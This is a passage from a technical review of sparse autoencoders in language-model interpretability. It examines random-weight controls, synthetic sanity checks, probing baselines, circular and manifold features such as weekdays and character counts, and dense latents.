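Smith also doubts that every direction has a meaning in terms of the model's input or output. A program may use a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step. The counter is essential to the program, but someone who only compared its values with the program's inputs might never work out what it was for. In small language models, he found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, although the text that activated them most strongly suggested something more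 specific. He concludes that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it.

His most far-reaching objection is that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he calls this tacit representation. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it has searched through thousands of possible continuations. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but it may have no internal variable that represents the reason. Explicit representations also need something to use them. If a network had a direction for the rule that governs knights, we would still have to explain how the network applies the rule, and that explanation must eventually end in machinery that simply behaves correctly.

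The chess example shows that tacit representation is possible, but not how common it is in language models. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights. His argument is therefore better evidence that a catalogue might be incomplete than of what it would leave out. It is a stronger objection to plans that need a complete catalogue, such as checking every feature of a model to establish that the model is safe.

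The disagreements between dictionaries fit Smith's view but don't prove it. A network might have one true set of features that current SAEs fail to find, as in Chanin and colleagues' toy model. In that case, the remedy would be a better method.

### Better training and several levels of detail

Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt at such a method. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, and each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. This should discourage absorption. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but no room for one for "short", turning off the general latent on "short" would worsen that dictionary's reconstruction, so training should keep the general latent active.

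Peng and colleagues mention such variants as a way to mitigate absorption. But Zhang and Wang found that Matryoshka SAEs have the other problem they identified. The success rate was 61.6% for the most dominant quarter and between 64.5% and 66.5% for the other three. Someone also has to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, which determine the levels of detail at which the SAE must describe the model.

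Several dictionary sizes could be correct if size acts as a kind of resolution, as Greenspan and colleagues suggested. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task. This view is a good answer to feature splitting, and it fits the finding that the latents of large dictionaries decompose into those of smaller ones.

Differences in level of detail are a weaker answer to absorption, because "starts with S, except for 'short'" isn't a useful concept at any level. They also don't explain why two dictionaries of the same size disagree. Each seed might select a different mixture of levels, but showing this would require finding that the latents in one SAE with no match in the other are parts or compounds of the other's latents.

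### Dictionaries as discovery tools

A dictionary may be useful even if it is not unique. Peng and colleagues distinguish between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one, and argue that this distinction explains why SAEs have done badly in some studies and well in others.

Most of the negative results involve concepts that the researchers specified in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found no advantage in using SAE latents instead of the model's own activations. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and additional training were also better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs detect concepts less well because an SAE's description contains less information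 than the activations it reconstructs.

Researchers can't train a classifier when they don't know which concept they are looking for, but an SAE gives them a list of candidates. Movva and colleagues used SAEs to find concepts that predict how many people will engage with a news headline, or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the concepts that a language model represents while it adds numbers or after it has written the first line of a poem. The Movva study shares several authors with the position paper, so it isn't independent support for the argument.

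Neither use requires a unique dictionary, because researchers can check each candidate separately. If references to protest predict engagement with headlines the SAE has never processed, the finding holds even if another seed would have produced a different list of candidates. Seed instability can help, since several SAEs will suggest more candidates than one. Researchers still need to intervene on the model to support claims about the model itself.

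A dictionary of this kind can't show that a model lacks a concept. If an SAE has no latent for deception, the model might still represent deception. The concept could be missing from a dictionary of that size, be spread among more specific latents, or appear only when the SAE is trained with a different seed.

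## Whether dictionary features come from the model or from the data and the method

Even if two SAEs learn all the same latents, that may be weak evidence about the model. The latents might match only because both SAEs were trained on the same text, or because their shared training objective favours those latents.

SAE latents can reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network has learned. Passages about giraffes share words that other passages lack, so they will form a cluster in the activations of almost any network that gives different words different vectors, and an SAE can turn that cluster into a latent. To test for this, researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and train an SAE on its activations. If the resulting latents look just as good as the original ones, their quality is not evidence of learning. This control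 does not test whether a trained network uses a latent. The model in Bushnaq's animal-drawing thought experiment has learned a great deal, but its later layers never use the giraffe latent that an SAE would find in them.

The SAE training method could also produce the latents. A sparsity objective favors compound latents whether or not the model uses them as units, and among tens of thousands of latents a few will match almost any concept by chance. The control for this keeps the trained network but fixes some of the SAE's weights at random values. If this SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, a high score is not evidence that the ordinary SAE found the model's features.

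### Networks with random weights

Sam Marks described an early version of the first control in the LessWrong exchange about SAEs and summary variables. With Aaron Mueller and David Bau, he trained SAEs on the MLPs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and then on the same model with randomised weights. Most latents from the random network were active on more than 10% of tokens, with no obvious pattern. The most interesting ones each tracked a single token, such as "man". The researchers also tried randomising everything except the embeddings, which are the learned vectors that represent tokens at the input. The best latents then responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Latents from the trained network looked much better.

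Marks also argued on theoretical grounds that the network should have learned most of the structure an SAE could find in its text, because training it to predict the next token rewards learning the text's correlations. This is plausible, but as Bushnaq pointed out, a network can learn a correlation without storing it as a separate unit.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on models from the same family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones, either keeping the trained embeddings or randomizing them too. They also used the models as they were before training. In another control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so that no pattern in the activations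 consistently corresponded to a word. They then trained SAEs on the residual stream. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of the latent and used it to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores with random input vectors were close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which fits what Marks found in Pythia-70m. Bricken and colleagues also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

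A short calculation shows how a random network can have interpretable latents. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sum of a few fixed directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ records which words or topics are present. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code $z$ is the same. An SAE that recovers $z$ has succeeded in the sense of the recovery theorems, but the features it finds come from the text. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found that a random MLP can make its input easier to describe sparsely, so a random network may add some apparent structure of its own. They leave open which effect matters more.

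The trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens each latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in the passages that activate it most. A latent that responds only to "man" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests that many of their latents were detectors for one or a few tokens.

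The answer therefore depends on the measure. A detector for the word "man" is very easy to describe, so it scores highly on a test of descriptions even though it involves hardly any computation. Templeton and colleagues' latent for many kinds of programming error would be much harder to explain as a property of single tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't establish that SAEs find something learned in trained models, not that SAEs fail to do so.

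Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In language, a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so the input is already a sparse code for meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in this way. If the statistics of text explain why random language models score highly, the gap between trained and random models should reappear in a domain like chess, as it did.

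In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter relays replies from Marks, Adam Karvonen and others, who accepted the results but thought the procedure for generating descriptions partly explained them. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the related criticism that a score based on a written description mixes the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent.

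### A test with known features

The second control tests the SAE itself, first on artificial data whose features are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with settings that matched the data: 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

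When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200, while the fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit on each input leaves less room for wrong solutions.

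Random directions almost certainly satisfy the spark condition for up to 50 active features, so the data determine the dictionary. Recovering it is still hard, because the other limit cited earlier, $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions for $k$ active features out of $m$, is about 101 here, and the space has 100. TopK's success confirms that the data contained enough information, so the other three failed because of the method.

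In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as researchers find in practice. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is largely because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences in the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, so an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing almost all of the features.

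This is strong evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the underlying features. It is weaker evidence about how much real SAEs miss, because random directions and independent features only roughly imitate a language model. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered the features best.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three constrained variants. One had a frozen decoder, so its decoder directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, so each latent's response to the input was a random projection, and training could adjust only its threshold and decoder direction. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random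 starting point. They added this variant because they had noticed that reconstruction quality levels off early in training, when most directions have barely moved.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents. Probing accuracy measures how well the best one or five latents detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
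|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test swaps some of the latents for one city, such as Paris, with those for another, such as Tokyo. A good edit makes the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

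In an automated interpretability test, a language model correctly predicted whether latents would be active 90% of the time for the ordinary SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Some latents in the constrained SAEs had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match ordinary SAEs is too strong. Their headline comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matched the SAEs on all of them. They repeated the training with three random seeds, two SAE designs and three model layers (two in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B). The ordinary SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. With only three seeds per comparison, the lack of a significant difference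 is poor evidence that two methods perform equally well.

The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, too. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a real feature at right angles to it. The rule allows the latent to end up at

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f ,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That is correct, but it doesn't stop latents from leaning strongly towards features. Even when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowered the explained variance to 0.69, the latents could reach a similarity of 0.31.

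The encoder matters even more. It determines when a latent is active, which interpretability and probing scores depend on, and both SAEs with constrained decoders had unconstrained encoders. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the proper control for these two measures, and it did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, on a test where guessing scores 0.5. It is still striking that random projections gave any readable latents, though this fits what Szegedy and colleagues had found with random directions in image classifiers.

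### When the measure is at fault

A small gap between an SAE and a random baseline may be due to flaws in the measure as well as in the SAE. Causal editing is the clearest case. Edits are scored both on changing the target fact and on leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the handicapped ones between 0.48 and 0.52. Neither kind was editing much, so we can learn almost nothing about their features from their similar scores in those layers.

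Probing with one latent has a different weakness. The test uses labelled examples to choose the best of 73,728 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary of that size will contain some good matches by chance. The ordinary SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five.

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard suite of tests that Korznikov and colleagues drew on. He checked how much each measure varies when repeated on the same SAE, whether it matches the ground truth on synthetic data, and whether it distinguishes between stages of an SAE's training. Two measures did so badly that he recommends abandoning them, though Korznikov and colleagues used neither. The rest were noisier than researchers had assumed.

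Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict on SAEs, and the results make that criticism convincing. A score of 0.90 means little until we know what a random baseline would get. A new SAE design that beat all three baselines by a wide margin would have much stronger evidence behind it. Researchers can also use measures based on the network itself, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did when they compared transcoders with the MLP layer's own response to small changes.

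### Knockoffs

Chance matches are a familiar problem in genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrows a statistical tool from such fields called knockoffs. He took the 512 most active latents, out of 32,768, from an SAE for Pythia-70M and recorded their activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. For each latent he generated a fake partner, which has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to whether the review is positive. He then trained one classifier on all 1,024 variables and compared the weight $\beta_j$ of each latent with the weight $\tilde\beta_j$ of its fake:

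$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

If a latent is irrelevant to sentiment, it is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by a wide margin is therefore an estimate of how many won by the same margin through luck. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1 ,$$

so that on average no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries. Enkhbayar selected 129 latents at a threshold of 0.158, which means that at most 11 can have lost to their fakes by that much.

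The guarantee requires an accurate model of how the latents vary together. Enkhbayar assumed a bell-shaped distribution, which fits latents poorly because their values are often exactly zero and never negative, so the 10% figure is approximate.

He concludes that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because the test checks only for a link to sentiment. A latent that perfectly tracked legal citations would fail. Passing doesn't show that a feature belongs to the model either, since a latent for the word "terrible" could pass even if it came from a network with random weights. Knockoffs protect well against chance matches between latents and a chosen label, which are one way the method can mislead, but they don't show whether a feature comes from the model or from its data.

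### Do latents fire on every relevant text?

A latent can miss text that fits its description, as the latent for words that start with S did. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. They used no written description, so a bad description couldn't lower the score.

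They applied the test to a public SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair, people compared some of the failed passages with the originals without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

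About 6% of the readable latents therefore covered half of their apparent concept or less. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out about 79% of the latents in this SAE, many of them rare or dependent on long contexts. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven SAE designs they tested. This fits the account of absorption and points to the training method as a source of the gaps, since training a larger SAE should not make the model's own concepts patchier.

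However, high sensitivity does not prove that the model learned the feature. A latent that detects a single token would probably pass the test easily, and random networks seem to produce many such latents.

### SAE probes against logistic regression

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should help researchers detect those concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training probes on latents and on raw activations. The latents contain no information that the activations lack, but training on them gives a probe a short list of meaningful directions, which should help most when data are scarce or unreliable.

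The researchers used 113 tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and with four other standard methods.

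For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the results on new data. This avoids crediting SAEs with wins that came from chance. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them made the average result on new data slightly worse. They also did not improve the average result when there were few examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression.

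They often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. On French text its AUC was only 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The latent was closer to a detector for an English expression than for a concept.

An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly ahead. It used a single dataset and took each latent's highest activation across the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they used the whole prompt, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But much of this apparent advantage came from a weak competing method, and the share fell to 8.7% when they gave that method a better way to use the whole prompt.

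One exception was a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its output often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the vote differed from the label on 25% of them. On that 25%, the latent matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did. But its accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also reveal that many labels were wrong.

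One objection to the study is that using the same layer for every task may have hurt SAEs more than logistic regression. A concept may have a clean latent in one layer and only scattered traces in another. Logistic regression can combine those traces, but a probe with a few latents cannot.

Even without that objection, the results mainly test whether latents match the concepts people choose to test. An SAE could recover a model's own units perfectly and still lose the comparison if "front-page headline" isn't one of those units. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. The French example is more informative because it shows a specific difference between a latent and its label.

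The argument about simple baselines has since continued over steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* is a reply to Wu and colleagues' negative results, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford's website. If that claim holds up, it would count in favour of SAEs as tools, but it would not settle where their directions come from, since Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs edited facts about cities as well as ordinary SAEs did.

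## Whether concepts are single sparse directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suit concepts that each lie along one direction and are absent from most inputs, but not every concept meets both conditions. The day of the week seems to occupy two dimensions, and position in the sentence is never absent because every token has one. An SAE will still produce latents for such concepts and may reconstruct the activations well. The latents may misdescribe the model, or they may be accurate but interpretable only in groups, which is a much smaller problem.

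### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. Two coordinates describe every day, and both are dense, since only Monday has a zero in either of them. Adding three days turns the circle by about 154.3 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.90 & -0.43 \\ 0.43 & -0.90 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}.$$

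| Day | Coordinates | Active latent | Active latent three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 2 | 5 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 3 | 6 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 4 | 7 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 5 | 1 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 6 | 2 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 7 | 3 |

The rotation takes Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday, so it needs no special rule for the end of the week.

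A dictionary can describe the same points with seven latents, one pointing at each day. The encoder

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.66\,d_i\cdot x - 1.66)$$

gives 1 for a latent's own day and 0 for the other six. An L1 penalty favours this description. It costs 1 for every day, whereas the two coordinates need four latents (because activations can't be negative) and cost about 1.27 on average.

With seven latents, the rule for adding three days becomes the lookup in the last two columns of the table, and covering every shift from one to seven days takes 49 entries. Someone who labelled the latents one at a time would not see why the entries follow a pattern. But the seven directions still lie in a plane, 51.4 degrees apart, so plotting them together would reveal the circle.

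### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such circles in real models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To test whether a feature requires several dimensions, they call it reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are either statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while breeds of dog would never be active together if each breed had its own axis.

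The circle of days meets neither condition for a split. Its two coordinates are not independent, because the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. Neither coordinate is usually zero, because any straight line passes through at most two of the seven points. By contrast, if each day had its own axis, every coordinate would be zero on six days out of seven. The circle contradicts the claim that every feature has a single dimension, but it lies in a plane, so it is still consistent with the broader idea that features add up.

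Engels and colleagues used an SAE to search for these features. They expected the SAE to represent a circle with many similar directions, so they sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. Three clusters each showed a circle, one with the days of the week in order around it, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

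To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation to a different day's point on the circle and set the rest of it to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has circles too, but it answered only 8 day and 10 month questions correctly, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can do arithmetic with it.

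The researchers also intervened in the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents from layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the original answer's score minus the new answer's, so a negative number means the edit worked. In layer 8, the SAE's plane gave −2.01 and a circle fitted directly to the activations gave −2.58. When they reused both in layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted circle only 0.03. This is good evidence for sparse dictionaries, because a group of latents identified a plane that the model uses and that carried over between layers, and it counts only against interpreting each latent separately.

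Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind and could not explain why. There may not be many, or their method may miss those with more than two dimensions.

### Addition without turning the circle

These experiments show that models read the day from a circle, but not that they add days by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked for the month six months after August, instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February.

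They showed this by copying part of the model's state between prompts. When they copied the state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from month questions into addition problems produced the expected sum (or the sum plus 100) more than 60% of the time, and never a month. They could not reliably find the circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs in layer 18.

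The model represents the sum on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the sum does not lie along a single direction either. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 are the same point, so the angle gives the last digit. Feucht and colleagues located these circles using ordinary addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the state also matter.

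The seven latents obscure a rotation, but this matters less because this model does not use the rotation to do the arithmetic. It may even convert sums to months with something like a lookup table. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying its state into an addition problem still produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so the conversion was often the step that failed. The circles for sums are still hard to reconcile with the view that each concept has one direction.

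### Seven states or a continuous ring

The points between the days on the circle might also have meanings. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" on a given day moved Mistral's state towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. The angle around the circle could therefore represent time continuously.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the clock time in sentences about each day and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Clock times shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along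 a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

They also wrote sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Uncertainty moved the state towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the days. When the two days were equally likely, the state was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

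A dictionary of seven latents suits this pattern well, because each latent could represent one day and a weaker activation could represent less certainty. The best-known example of a circular concept is therefore weaker evidence against sparse dictionaries than it first appeared. But there are only seven days, and Gupta and colleagues accept that a concept with continuous values, such as colour, may behave differently. Their measurements of how strongly small changes affect later layers also showed seven separate states, though this pattern came partly from the model's scores for the names of the days.

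### Counting characters along a curve

The character count of a line of text can take many more values than the day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. It also has to infer the width from earlier lines and compute whether the next word fits.

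Ten latents in the researchers' sparse dictionary of 10 million tracked the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count increased. The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

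Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count within this subspace also changed whether the model broke the line. So the subspace is natural in the causal sense for this task.

The curve explains a step that is hard to see in a list of latents. An attention head compares two positions in a text by transforming their vectors and multiplying them together. If both the count $i$ and the line width $k$ lay along single directions, the result would be proportional to $ik$, which has no peak as the count approaches the width. On a circle, the head can turn the count by an angle $\varphi$ and obtain

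$$\cos(\theta_i + \varphi - \theta_k),$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$ are the angles for the count and the width. This is largest when the width is ahead of the count by $\varphi$, so the head responds just before the end of the line. The model does something similar on its more complicated curve. Before the transformation, the cosine similarity between directions for counts and widths never exceeds about 0.25. Inside the head, it reaches almost 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of the remaining space.

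Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation. They say dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking a simple operation into many small interactions. But they had made little progress when they first tried to study the task without the latents, and they began to suspect a curve when they found several counting latents active together. This case therefore supports using dictionaries to discover structure, though the latents alone don't give the simplest account of it.

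### How SAEs divide up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent a curved concept. It can capture the curve with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the subspace containing the curve, much as two coordinates describe the circle of days. It can also tile the curve, with each latent covering one part, like the latents for single days. They call the intermediate case dilution, in which many overlapping latents represent the curve together and no small group is enough.

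They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. An SAE with 512 latents captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many latents it took to rebuild curves for concepts such as temperature, colour and age. Adding latents kept improving the reconstructions well past the number of dimensions each curve occupied, so these SAEs were in the diluted regime. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in each decade, while others responded to the decade itself.

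Dilution is a fault in the dictionary as well as in how people read it, because the SAE could have used a smaller, more coherent group of features. The reconstruction still contains the curve, so the information is preserved but badly organised.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds disagree. For example, two SAEs could divide the same circle at different points and both be correct. This is plausible, but it needs a direct test of whether the latents that two SAEs don't share cover the same curves. Curves also can't explain the failures in Chanin and colleagues' toy model of absorption, where every feature was a single direction.

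If only groups of latents have a clear meaning, researchers need a way to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues adapted the Ising model of tiny magnets. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active by itself. After controlling for all the other latents, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Latents that jointly span a subspace should have positive couplings, and latents for different days should have negative ones.

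They compared the couplings with other measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three groups well, as did a simpler measure of which latents were active together. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate them well. The method also recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The nine-latent comparison was small, however, and Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping a workaround until researchers can train dictionaries to find curves directly.

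### Structure among the directions

The directions of latents can still reveal their broad topic, even if they don't identify which latents belong to one curve. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped about 16,000 latents from a Gemma 2 2B SAE by whether they were active in the same 256-token stretches of text. Latents for mathematics and code formed one group and also tended to point in similar directions. A classifier could predict a latent's group from its direction far more accurately than from random directions.

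Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They first searched SAE directions and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations for known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and found much clearer parallelograms after removing directions unrelated to meaning, including one that tracked word length. But some improvement was inevitable, because their method used the known groups of pairs to choose which directions to keep and favoured those that made each group compact. The result also concerns activations, so it doesn't show that SAE latents form parallelograms.

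The grouping by topic is better evidence, because we wouldn't expect it if the features were independent and their directions were spread as far apart as possible. It suggests that the features in a dictionary are related to each other, but an SAE can find the right directions without describing those relationships.

### Latents that are active most of the time

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens, although training is meant to prevent this. Researchers have suspected that these latents are a by-product of training, and some have added penalties to remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this suspicion on latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

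Researchers took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The results were similar for two dictionary sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

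This is strong evidence that the latents reflect something in the activations rather than training noise. It doesn't show that the model uses them, since any direction with large, consistent variation could produce the same result.

Many dense latents came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. An SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Labelling each member separately would split one variable in half. Sun and colleagues identified several roles:

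| Type of latent | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Confidence | How widely the model spreads its predictions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most |

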